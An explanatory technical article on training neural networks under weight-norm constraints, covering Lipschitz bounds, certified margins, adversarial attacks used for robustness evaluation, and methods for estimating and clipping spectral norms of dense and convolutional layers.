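# Projecting neural networks onto constraint sets during training, and what it does for adversarial robustness

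## What does it mean to project a network onto a constraint set, and what is it meant to prevent?

To project a neural network onto a constraint set during training, a program checks after each step whether the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, still belong to a set that the designer chose beforehand. If they do not, the program moves them to the nearest point in the set. *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* (Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil, 2020) uses projection to keep a network near its earlier weights while adapting it to a new task with little data. Projection is also used for robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same when an attacker alters the input slightly. For that purpose, the set usually consists of matrices that cannot stretch their input by much, though some methods limit the network's outputs instead.

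Most of the networks in this field are classifiers. A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, passes it through a series of layers, and returns one score for each possible class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Most layers multiply their input by a matrix of weights. Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the scores fit the correct labels badly. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and an ordinary update moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The usual measure of a trained classifier is clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test inputs it gets right.

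### Small changes that flip the answer

A network with high accuracy on clean inputs can still give very fragile answers. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed by a small, deliberately chosen amount so that the network misclassifies it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give a definition that a program can check. For an input x that the network classifies correctly, an adversarial example is any valid image z within distance ε (epsilon) of x for which the network scores a wrong class highest. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, under a chosen measure of distance. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, use the term for the point within the budget where the loss is highest. Such a point exists for every input, even when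 no permitted change can alter the network's answer, so Croce and Hein's definition is better for counting failures.

The budget depends on the norm, the rule for turning a list of changes into a single size. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single number. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image contains 3,072 numbers. If an attacker shifts every one of them by 8/255 (about 0.031, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1), the change has size 0.031 in the maximum norm and about 1.74 in the Euclidean norm. A value of ε is therefore meaningless without its norm, and robustness figures that use different norms are not directly comparable.

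A network's Lipschitz constant limits how far its scores can move when the input moves by ε. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which |f(u) − f(v)| ≤ L·|u − v| for every pair of inputs u and v. For f(x) = 3x, the constant is 3. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its curve is steepest at x = 0, where the slope is 1/4, so its Lipschitz constant is 1/4, and moving the input by 0.2 can move the output by at most 0.05.

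Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) note in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that earlier work had reported the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant as 1. The constant is 1/4, so 1 is a valid Lipschitz bound, a number the constant cannot exceed, but it is four times too large. Bounds for whole networks can also be too large. The exact constant of a trained network is normally unknown, and Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the easily computed bound, the product of the individual layers' constants, is typically far too pessimistic.

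The same tutorial illustrates what the constraint is meant to prevent by plotting the margin around one photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. In an ordinary 56-layer network, the margin is a seemingly safe 10.2 at the photograph itself but falls to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. In a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the margin falls slowly enough that the answer provably stays the same out to a distance of about 0.24. Because this is only one image, it illustrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how often the constraint helps.

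### The training loop

Projected training adds one step to the ordinary training loop. After the usual gradient update on each batch, the program checks whether the new weights are in the constraint set. If they aren't, it replaces them with a nearest point in the set.

A simple example is a score that depends on two inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with the weights constrained to the disc of radius 1 around the origin. Suppose the weights are (0.9, 0.3), which lies inside the disc, and a training update adds (0.3, 0.6). The new weights are (1.2, 0.9), which lies outside the disc because its length is √(1.44 + 0.81) = 1.5. The nearest point of the disc is on the straight line back to the origin, so projection divides both weights by 1.5, giving (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1.

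For this simple score, the length of the weight vector is also the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm. An attacker who moves the input by 0.1 could shift the score by up to 0.15 before the projection, but only by up to 0.10 after it.

The projection undoes only part of the update. If the next batch again adds (0.3, 0.6), the weights go to (1.1, 1.2) and the projection returns them to about (0.68, 0.74). Their length has not changed, but they have turned towards the direction that lowers the loss. A network at its limit can keep learning this way as long as what it has to learn does not require longer weights.

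In a deep network, each weight matrix usually has its own limit and is projected separately. Projection moves the weights to the nearest point in the constraint set, which depends on how distance is measured. The classical proof that projected gradient descent converges requires Euclidean distance. Gouk and colleagues point out that Adam, one of the most common update rules in deep learning, has no such guarantee even without constraints, and they chose whichever distance made the projection quick to compute. The choice affects which point in the set the weights move to, but they satisfy the constraint either way.

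Their projection limited the distance from a starting point. Two years earlier, Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, had used the same kind of loop to limit sensitivity. They computed an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant and trained under a limit on it. They wanted better accuracy on new data, but research on robustness uses much the same methods.

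### Two other ways to impose the limit

The most common alternative is a penalty, an extra term in the loss that grows as the weights move away from where the designer wants them. A penalty discourages the weights from leaving the constraint set but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance from some point of length 1.5. Adding λ/2 times the squared length of the weights moves the minimum to length 1.5/(1 + λ), so λ = 0.5 puts it on the edge of the unit disc. If the data had put the original minimum at length 3, the same λ would leave the weights at length 2, well outside the disc. The λ needed to meet a given limit therefore depends on the data and isn't known in advance.

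For linear models with well-behaved losses, each penalty strength corresponds to some hard limit. Gouk and colleagues, in the fine-tuning paper, explain why this equivalence fails in practice for deep networks. It holds only at a point where the penalised loss has stopped changing, and people normally stop training when accuracy levels off, which can happen while the loss is still falling. They also compared the two approaches on a 101-layer network, using Euclidean distance from the starting weights for both. Projection gave higher clean accuracy on six of seven image datasets, including 69.6% against 60.2% on photographs of aircraft. The exception was Caltech-256, a collection of everyday objects, where the penalty reached 79.9% and projection 78.5%. These experiments included no attacks, so they support hard limits as a training method but don't show whether they improve robustness.

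Reparametrisation ensures that the weights always satisfy the constraint by computing them from free parameters, which training adjusts, using a formula whose result always lies in the constraint set. For the disc, the free parameters could be any vector v, and the weights could be v itself if its length is at most 1 and v divided by its length otherwise. Free parameters of (1.2, 0.9) then give weights of (0.8, 0.6), the same point that projection produced. Projection starts the next update from (0.8, 0.6), whereas reparametrisation starts it from (1.2, 0.9) and calculates the gradient through the formula.

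Brau and colleagues note that this adds computation to training, because the computer must evaluate the formula and differentiate through it on every pass through the network. After training, it can usually compute the weights once and store them, so the finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

Some methods don't fit neatly into one of these categories. Cisse and colleagues call part of their algorithm for Parseval networks a projection, but it takes only a single approximate step towards the set, and Brau and colleagues classify the method as a penalty. Other optimisers move the weights along the surface of the allowed set, so the weights never leave it and need no correction.

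### How an attack searches for a failure

To test any of these networks, somebody has to look for adversarial examples. The oldest cheap way is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

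x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

The perturbation uses the whole budget in the maximum norm in one step. It works because small changes to many inputs add up. In a linear score with n weights of average size m, the perturbation shifts the score by εmn. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 0.96, although no pixel value changes by more than about 0.031.

This step is the worst possible change for a linear classifier with two classes, but only an approximation of it for a deep network. Even so, in a 2014 paper it made a network misclassify 89.4% of altered handwritten digits at ε = 0.25. Adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples generated against the current network, cut that error to 17.9% in the same paper. The 17.9% figure covers only the one-step attack, and later researchers found serious weaknesses in defences built against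 a single step.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent the standard test of adversarial robustness. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget and takes many small steps in the direction that raises the loss. If a step goes beyond the budget, the attacker replaces the result with the nearest permitted input. In the maximum norm, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. Projected training applies the same kind of projection to the weights, whereas this attack applies it to the input and leaves the weights fixed.

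Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients would do much better. Croce and Hein later found cases where the attack did badly, and attributed this to its fixed step size and usual loss function.

Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that the user does not tune. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the network for its scores, up to 5,000 times per image.

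### Why the true figure lies between two others

Attacked accuracy is accuracy on inputs altered by a named attack. It equals or overstates robustness because no attack tries every point inside the budget. If the attack fails on an image, the image counts as correctly classified, even if the budget contains an adversarial example that the attack missed.

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradients uninformative, so gradient attacks fail although adversarial examples exist. Croce and Hein describe how this can happen when all of a classifier's scores are multiplied by the same large number. The classifier's answers stay the same, but the gradient of the usual loss can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero. In one published CIFAR-10 network, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, so projected gradient descent had almost no gradient to follow. Dividing the scores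 by a constant made the assessment of the network's robustness much more accurate.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They offered AutoAttack as a minimum test and did not claim that it finds every weakness. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench lists AutoAttack's result for each defence alongside the best known figure, which may be lower if a stronger attack has since been tried.

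Certified accuracy, by contrast, can underestimate robustness. It is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no change within the budget can alter the answer. A proof based on a Lipschitz bound checks that the margin is larger than the most it could shrink under that bound. An input can fail this check even when no adversarial example exists, because the bound may be well above the true Lipschitz constant, and the true constant measures the network's steepest slope anywhere, which may occur far from that input.

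Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test images right, an attack flips 250 of those answers, and a proof shows that 500 of them cannot be flipped. Clean accuracy is 90%, attacked accuracy 65% and certified accuracy 50%. The true robust accuracy on these images is between 50% and 65%, provided the attack and the proof used the same norm and ε. A better attack could lower the upper figure and a tighter proof could raise the lower one, with no change to the network. Closing the gap completely requires determining, for every image, whether an adversarial example exists. Brau and colleagues note that this problem is NP-complete for common networks, which in practice means the known exact methods require too much computation as networks grow.

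## Why should limiting the weights limit what a small change of input can do?

Limiting a layer's weights limits how much that layer can enlarge the difference between the original input and the altered one. Multiplying the limits for all the layers gives a limit on how much the network's output can change. This takes only a few multiplications, while checking every permitted change to an image would take too much computation.

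### From one layer to the whole network

A fully connected layer turns an input x into Wx + b, where W is its weight matrix and b is a list of constants. If an attacker replaces an input u with v, the constants cancel and the output changes by W(v − u). The layer's Lipschitz constant is the operator norm of W, the largest factor by which W can lengthen any vector. Its value depends on how length is measured. In the Euclidean norm it is the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of W. In the maximum norm it is the largest sum of the absolute values of the weights in a row.

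A linear layer whose weight matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) turns an input change of (0.1, 0.1) into an output change of (0.2, 0). The Euclidean length grows from about 0.14 to 0.20, a factor of √2, while the maximum norm doubles. No other input change grows by a larger factor in either norm, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is √2 in the Euclidean norm and 2 in the maximum norm.

A network applies nonlinear functions, called activation functions, between its matrices. The most common, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It never moves two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1. Luo and colleagues list the same value for tanh and softplus, but about 1.1 for Swish and 1.13 for GELU. These constants multiply across layers, so 28 GELU layers in a row increase the bound by a factor of about 30.

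The same survey corrects the constant for softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. Gouk and colleagues used 1, but the exact value is 1/2. With two classes of probability p and 1 − p, softmax stretches a change of scores by at most 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 1/2 when both classes are equally likely. The correction halves the bound on how far the probabilities can move, but does not affect the margin rule below, which uses the scores before softmax.

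If one layer enlarges a difference by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together enlarge it by at most L₁L₂. The product of all the layers' Lipschitz constants is therefore a Lipschitz bound for the whole network, and it can grow exponentially with depth. With 28 layers and activations whose Lipschitz constant is 1, a limit of 1.1 per layer gives a bound of about 14, and a limit of 2 gives about 270 million. A limit of 0.9 gives about 0.05, so the scores could barely change with the image. Designers therefore usually choose a limit of 1 or very close to it.

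Many networks also contain residual blocks, which add the input x to a function of it, giving x + φ(x). The constants add, so the bound for the block is 1 plus the constant of φ. Even if every φ has a constant of 1, each block can double a difference, and twelve successive blocks have a bound of 2¹² = 4,096. Luo and colleagues prove that, for networks with any pattern of such shortcuts, multiplying the constants along each route from input to output and adding the products gives a bound. Cisse and colleagues avoided the growth by replacing the sum with a weighted average, whose constant is at most 1 if both parts have constants of at most 1.

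The argument fails for standard self-attention, the part of a transformer that compares each element of a sequence with every other. Its sensitivity grows with the size of the input, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. Luo and colleagues describe a variant that compares elements by distance instead of by multiplying them together. This variant has a finite bound, although the bound grows with the length of the sequence.

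### What the bound implies for the loss and for the answer

Cisse and colleagues used the product bound to limit the loss under attack. A change of size ε in the input moves the scores by at most Lε, where L is a Lipschitz bound for the network. If the loss has a Lipschitz constant λ with respect to the scores, it can then rise by at most λLε. This holds for every input, so it also holds on average:

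average loss under the worst attack ≤ average clean loss + λLε

The log-loss, the usual classification loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Its Lipschitz constant is at most √2 in the Euclidean norm and at most 2 in the maximum norm. Suppose the average clean loss is 0.3 and the attacker has a Euclidean budget of 36/255, about 0.14. The average loss under attack is then at most about 0.5 if the network's Lipschitz constant L is 1, and at most about 3.3 if L is 15.

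A network can have a low average loss and still make many errors. When it misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that image is at least ln 2, about 0.69. An average loss of 0.5 therefore allows errors on up to 72% of the images. The inequality explains why lowering L should help, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer will withstand the attack.

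Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that an attacker with Euclidean budget ε can reduce an individual input's margin by at most √2·Lε. The attacker can move the list of scores by a distance of at most Lε. To change the answer, the attacker has to lower the correct class's score by a and raise a rival's by b, with a + b at least as large as the margin. The distance limit requires a² + b² ≤ (Lε)², so a + b is greatest when a and b are both Lε/√2, which gives a sum of √2·Lε. The same limit applies to every rival, so it holds whichever class comes second after the attack.

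The answer cannot change while

margin > √2 · L · ε

and dividing both sides by √2·L gives the radius within which the answer is safe. An image with a margin of 1.2 is safe out to a Euclidean distance of about 0.85 if L = 1. If L = 15, the same margin protects it only out to about 0.057.

Luo and colleagues give the rule for other norms, with a different factor in place of √2. In the maximum norm the factor is 2, because the attacker can move both scores by the full Lε at once.

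Tsuzuku and colleagues also derived a sharper version of their rule. It bounds only the layers before the last, then uses the distance between the last-layer weights of the two competing classes. If those weights are similar, the two scores rise and fall together, so an attacker has difficulty changing the gap between them. The simple rule applies the same bound to every pair of classes, however similar their weights.

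Both rules require L to be an upper bound, because an underestimate would give a radius within which an attack could succeed.

### How loose the product can be

Multiplying the layers' constants often gives too high a bound, because the direction that one layer stretches most is often not the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and multiplies the second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and doubles the second. Each layer has a spectral norm of 2, so the product bound is 4. Together they multiply both numbers by 0.2, so the bound is twenty times too high. Scaling each matrix down to a norm of 1 would reduce the true constant from 0.2 to 0.05, even though the pair was already insensitive.

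Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured the gap between the product bound and the steepest slope they could find by sampling inputs, using networks trained without any constraint. For a small classifier of points in a plane, they sampled a million points across the whole input area. The steepest slope was about 144, and the product bound was 389. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, the product bound was about 40 orders of magnitude above the steepest slope they found at a sample of training images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The product bound was already around 10²⁷ before training began.

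Sampling can miss steeper slopes elsewhere, so part of that gap might be real sensitivity. Khromov and Singh looked for steeper slopes in a smaller network of the same family by blending the 1,000 images where the slope was steepest. The slopes at the blends were steeper than at ordinary training images, but less than twice as steep. It therefore seems very unlikely that sampling missed a slope steep enough to close the gap.

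The margin rule with a product bound therefore guarantees practically nothing for an ordinary deep network, but it guarantees more when training uses the bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated three sources of slack in a small network for 28-by-28-pixel images. Without regularisation, most of the slack came from multiplying the layers' constants, which gave a bound about 39.9 times the network's overall constant. Using that overall constant everywhere, instead of the slope near each image, added a factor of 1.13, and the remaining gap to the nearest adversarial example that an attack found added a factor of 1.82. After training with a loss that included the bound, the factor of 39.9 fell to 1.42, and the median guaranteed radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02.

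These ratios are approximate, because the researchers also had to estimate the true constants by sampling slopes. Still, the drop from 39.9 to 1.42 suggests that the looseness of the bound comes largely from how people train networks. Training that penalizes a high bound favors weights for which the bound is close to the true constant.

### Why a smaller constant is not enough

Under the margin rule, a network can satisfy the constraint without becoming more robust, simply by shrinking its scores. Dividing all the scores of the network with L = 15 and a margin of 1.2 by 10 lowers the bound to 1.5 and the margin to 0.12, so the safe radius is still about 0.057. The highest score is still the highest, so the network gives the same answer as before to every input, clean or altered.

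Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) observed in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing the scores of any network with a finite constant L by L gives a network with constant 1 and the same decisions, accuracy and robustness. They concluded that a limit of 1 does not restrict which classifications a network can represent, which is relevant to whether the limit reduces clean accuracy. It also follows that we can't infer a network's robustness from a constant of 1 without knowing its margins.

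Batch normalisation can undo a constraint in a similar way. A batch normalisation layer divides each of its inputs by that input's typical spread over the training data, then multiplies the result by a learned factor. If a projection halves the weights of the layer before it, the spread halves too, and dividing by the smaller spread restores the original scale. Limiting the weight matrices therefore does not limit the network's sensitivity unless the normalisation layers are limited too.

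The constraint is useful when the loss rewards a large margin and enlarging the scores can't produce one. How strongly the ordinary log-loss rewards a large margin depends on its temperature τ, which multiplies the scores. (Some papers divide by the temperature instead, which reverses its meaning.) For two classes, the log-loss pushes on each training image with a strength proportional to 1/(1 + e^(τm)), where m is the margin. At τ = 1, the push on an image with a margin of 0.2 is 90% as strong as on an image exactly on the boundary, so training keeps widening margins that are already positive. At τ = 50, it is less than 0.01% as strong, so training concentrates on images that are still wrong or nearly wrong, which favours accuracy over margin.

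Béthune and colleagues showed that raising τ under a fixed limit has the same effect on the loss as raising the limit L. A constrained network trained at very high τ behaves much like an unconstrained one. At very low τ, training maximises the average margin, which can leave many images misclassified. *LipSSD* (2026) applies the same adjustment to object detection, where a network has to locate objects as well as name them. It uses the temperature only in the part of the loss for naming, where a setting that raises accuracy also lowers robustness.

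*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) shows that rescaling a finished network cannot improve its guaranteed radius, for the reason above. The paper also compares how rescaling and training under a limit affect calibration, the agreement between a network's confidence and how often it is right. A network trained with L = 1 was best calibrated when its scores were multiplied by about 1.85. Among networks trained under different limits, the best calibrated had a limit of about 32. If training under a limit only rescaled the scores, these two figures would have matched. Chiron and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the L = 1 network's much lower accuracy, which means that the limit changed what the network learned.

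Tsuzuku and colleagues built the margin rule into the loss. During training, they added √2·L·c to the score of every wrong class, where c is the radius they wanted to protect. An image then counts as correctly classified only if its margin exceeds √2·L·c. Shrinking the scores does not help, because the added amount shrinks with L.

They compared this method with three others on photographs of house numbers, using a 16-layer residual network and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to search for a small Euclidean perturbation. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

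| Training method | Clean accuracy | Attacked, ε = 0.2 | Attacked, ε = 0.5 | Attacked, ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay (penalty on squared weights) | 98.3 | 72.4 | 21.0 | 2.0 |
| Parseval network | 98.3 | 71.4 | 17.9 | 0.9 |
| Penalty on spectral norms | 98.3 | 73.7 | 20.4 | 1.4 |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.4 | 86.9 | 55.1 | 17.7 |

The two methods that act on the matrices alone did about as well as ordinary weight decay, as the scale argument predicts. Lipschitz-margin training did much better under attack but lost about two points of clean accuracy. Unlike the others, it required a margin and included the batch normalisation layers in the bound, and the effects of these two differences cannot be separated in this comparison. The attack was fairly mild, with 100 steps and no random restarts, so the true robustness of all four networks may be lower than measured.

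### From Euclidean distance to pixel values

Most of these guarantees use the Euclidean norm, whereas many attacks limit the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any pixel value. If an attacker changes all n numbers of an image by δ, the Euclidean size of the change is δ√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so √n is about 55, and a guarantee for changes of Euclidean size up to ε covers every maximum-norm attack only up to about ε/55.

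A Euclidean radius of 36/255 guarantees only about 0.65/255 per value when every pixel value changes at once, which is less than the 1/255 steps in which ordinary image files store brightness. The guarantee covers larger changes to fewer values, such as 36 steps to a single value or one step to any 1,296 of the 3,072 values. It doesn't cover one step to all of them, which is the kind of change that the fast gradient sign method makes.

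The common budget of 8/255 per pixel value has a Euclidean size of about 1.74. A network with L = 1 would need a margin of about 2.5 on any image it protects from a change of that size.

Tsuzuku and colleagues had this problem with their 28-by-28-pixel images, for which the factor is 28. Their median guaranteed radius of 1.02 became 0.036 in the maximum norm. They acknowledged that an earlier method, designed for the maximum norm and tested on the same network, had protected more than 94% of images against changes of up to 0.1, although it required much more computation.

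The alternative is to use the maximum norm throughout the argument and limit each layer's largest row sum instead of its spectral norm. This limit is much stricter. A row of 3,072 equal weights with Euclidean length 1 has a row sum of about 55, so the weights would have to shrink by that factor to bring the sum down to 1. Cisse and colleagues described how to rescale the rows to meet this limit, but in their experiments they constrained only the Euclidean length.

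## How are weights projected onto a norm ball?

A norm ball is the set of all matrices whose norm is at most a chosen limit. In their 2018 paper on Lipschitz continuity, Gouk and colleagues keep every layer of a network inside such a ball. After each training update, they replace each weight matrix W with

W / max(1, ‖W‖/λ)

where ‖W‖ is the operator norm of the matrix and λ is the limit. If the norm is already within the limit, the divisor is 1 and the matrix stays as it is. Otherwise the formula divides every weight by ‖W‖/λ, which brings the norm down to exactly λ.

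All layers have the same λ, so a plain network of d layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most λᵈ if its activations have Lipschitz constants of at most 1. The projection works with any optimiser, because it comes after the update and doesn't depend on how the optimiser computed that update. Gouk and colleagues used it with a variant of Adam and with stochastic gradient descent with momentum.

### Three norms and what they cost

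The formula works for any operator norm, because dividing a matrix by a number divides its norm by the same number. Gouk and colleagues use the spectral norm, and also the largest row sum and the largest column sum of absolute weights. The largest column sum is the operator norm when the size of a change is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has a largest column sum of 7, a largest row sum of 9, and a largest singular value of √45, about 6.7. With a limit of 1, the formula would divide the matrix by one of these three numbers, depending on the norm.

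A computer can calculate the row and column sums exactly and quickly because it reads each weight only once. This takes about a million additions for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix. Calculating the exact spectral norm takes much longer. Luo and colleagues note that the time for classical methods grows with the cube of the matrix's width, which means on the order of a billion operations for the same matrix. Repeating that for every layer after every update would be too slow, so most programs estimate the spectral norm.

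### Scaling and clipping

Any matrix stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions, and the singular values are the stretching factors. The formula above, a scaling projection, divides all the singular values by the same number. Singular-value clipping lowers only the singular values above the limit.

The matrix diag(3, 1) triples the first of two numbers and leaves the second unchanged. With a limit of 1, scaling gives diag(1, 1/3) and clipping gives diag(1, 1). Both results satisfy the limit, but scaling also shrinks the second number to a third of its size, even though the original matrix didn't stretch it.

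Gouk and colleagues describe their formula as a projection to the closest matrix in the ball, measuring distance by the operator norm of the difference. This is correct, but the closest matrix isn't unique. Reducing the matrix's norm from 3 to 1 requires a change of at least 2 in the spectral norm. Scaling and clipping both change the matrix by exactly 2, as does replacing it with diag(1, x) for any x between −1 and 1.

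Clipping and scaling move a matrix by different distances in the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The Frobenius norm of the difference between two matrices is the Euclidean distance between them when each is written out as a list of weights. Clipping moves diag(3, 1) by 2 and scaling moves it by about 2.11, and no other matrix in the ball is as close as the clipped one. Clipping is therefore the projection that the classical convergence proof for projected gradient descent requires.

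Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024), in *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, argue that scaling can harm training because it may replace a layer with one that behaves very differently. A single projection usually changes little, since one update seldom takes a matrix far outside the ball, but the changes can accumulate. Suppose each update raises the largest singular value by 2% and scaling brings it back. A direction that the updates don't strengthen then shrinks by about 2% each time, and after 100 updates it has about 14% of its original strength.

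Clipping avoids this loss but requires computing every singular value above the limit, along with its singular vectors. Scaling requires only the largest singular value, which is probably why the early methods used scaling.

### Why convolutions are harder

Image classifiers consist mostly of convolutional layers. A convolutional layer computes each output value from a small patch of its input, using the same weights, called the kernel, at every position. The layer is still linear, so it corresponds to a matrix, but that matrix is far larger than the kernel. A layer with 3-by-3 patches and 64 channels in and out has 36,864 weights. On a 32-by-32 image, its matrix has 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns, or more than four billion entries.

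The row and column sums of a convolutional layer's matrix are still easy to compute, because each filter's weights repeat throughout the matrix. For the maximum norm, which is the largest row sum, the program adds up the absolute values of the weights that feed each output channel and takes the largest total. For the largest column sum, it does the same with the weights that read from each input channel.

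In 2017, Yoshida and Miyato used a shortcut for the spectral norm, flattening the kernel into a small matrix and computing that matrix's largest singular value. Gouk and colleagues tried this on randomly chosen single filters and found that the result was always very different from the layer's norm.

A convolutional layer's norm can be larger than the Euclidean length of its flattened kernel. For example, a 3-by-3 blurring filter with nine weights of 1/9 has a flattened length of 1/3. But applying the filter to a uniformly grey image returns the same image, apart from the edges, so the layer's norm is about 1. The two differ because the flattened kernel describes the effect on only one patch, while in the layer each pixel belongs to nine overlapping patches, so changing it affects nine outputs.

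For a single k-by-k filter that wraps around at the edges, the layer's norm is between 1 and k times the norm of the flattened kernel. Limiting the flattened kernel's norm to 1 could therefore leave a 3-by-3 layer with a norm of 3. If 28 successive layers all had that norm, the product bound would be about 2 × 10¹³ instead of 1.

Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, showed how to compute all the singular values exactly for convolutions that wrap around, so that a patch at the right edge continues on the left. When such a layer receives a regular wave pattern, it returns waves of the same frequency, with only their strength and position changed. A Fourier transform therefore makes it possible to treat each frequency separately. With m channels and an n-by-n image, this means decomposing n² small matrices of size m by m instead of one matrix with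 n²m rows. For the 64-channel layer above, this takes roughly a million times fewer operations, ignoring constant factors.

Most practical layers surround the image with zeros instead of wrapping around, and some skip positions, a setting called stride. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues warn that the wrap-around approximation can be far off for these layers, and the original method does not cover stride.

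### Power iteration

Gouk and colleagues estimate the spectral norm with power iteration, which doesn't need the full matrix. It starts with a random input x, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, and repeats. Each round multiplies the part of x along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the direction with the largest singular value soon dominates. The estimate of the norm is ‖Wx‖/‖x‖, the factor by which W stretches the current x.

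For example, the matrix diag(3, 1) has a spectral norm of 3. Power iteration starting from the vector (1, 1) gives a first estimate of 2.24. One round changes the vector to (9, 1) and the estimate to 2.98, and a second round changes them to (81, 1) and 2.9998.

For a convolutional layer, multiplying by W means running the convolution without its bias, and multiplying by the transpose of W means running the transposed convolution that training already uses to send gradients back through the layer. Both use the layer's actual padding and stride. This adds little computation, because only one input passes through the layer instead of a whole batch.

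Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues get the same product, WᵀWx, from automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients in training. WᵀWx is the gradient of half the squared length of the layer's output without the added constants. Their method therefore works for any linear layer, or several in a row, without a hand-written transpose. It can also track several of the largest singular values at once.

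### When the estimate is too low

Power iteration that stops early can underestimate the norm but never overestimate it, because the norm is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any input, and the estimate is the factor for one input. Scaling by an underestimate leaves the matrix outside the ball. For example, if the limit is 1, the true norm is 3, and the estimate is 2.8, dividing by 2.8 gives a matrix with norm 1.07. Across 28 such layers, the product bound would be about 6.9 instead of 1. If the estimate is below the limit while the true norm is above it, the program doesn't project the matrix.

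Luo and colleagues report that after T rounds the error is proportional to σ₂/σ₁ raised to the power T, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the largest and second-largest singular values. Ten rounds reduce this factor to about 0.001 if σ₂ is half of σ₁, but only to 0.90 if σ₂ is 99% of σ₁. Even in the second case the estimate is close to σ₁, because a mixture of two directions with nearly equal singular values gives a result near the larger one. A starting vector with almost no component along the top direction is a bigger problem, because the program may miss that direction for many rounds.

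Gouk and colleagues saw signs of the problem when they trained small networks to fit a curve with one input and one output. With the same λ, the fit varied with the norm used for the constraint. They attributed the behaviour of the Euclidean version to underestimated spectral norms, but suspected the other differences came from how training proceeded.

The usual remedy is to save the vector from each training step and start from it at the next. Because the weights change little per step, the saved vector is already close to the new top direction. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that, after ten initial rounds, one round per update was enough to track the largest singular value.

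This makes the estimate good enough for training, but the margin rule still needs an upper bound on the norms of the finished weights.

### Clipping a convolution

Clipping a convolution's singular values also may not give a matrix that corresponds to any kernel of the original size. For example, a filter that adds each value in a list of four to its neighbour, wrapping around at the end, has singular values 2, √2, √2 and 0. Clipping them at 1 gives 1, 1, 1 and 0. A filter with two weights can have a singular value of 0 only if the weights are equal in magnitude, and its singular values are then always in the proportions 2 : √2 : √2 : 0. Exact clipping would therefore need a wider filter.

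Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues prove a related restriction. In a wrap-around convolution with one input channel, all but at most two of the singular values come in equal pairs. So if a method chooses new singular values first and then searches for a kernel that has them, that kernel may not exist.

Their own method, FastClip, changes the kernel directly. It finds the input direction v that the layer stretches most, by a factor σ₁, then adjusts the weights by gradient descent so that the layer stretches v by the limit c instead. For an ordinary matrix, one full step lowers σ₁ to c and leaves every other singular value unchanged. A convolution applies the same weights at every position, and the researchers needed smaller steps for stability.

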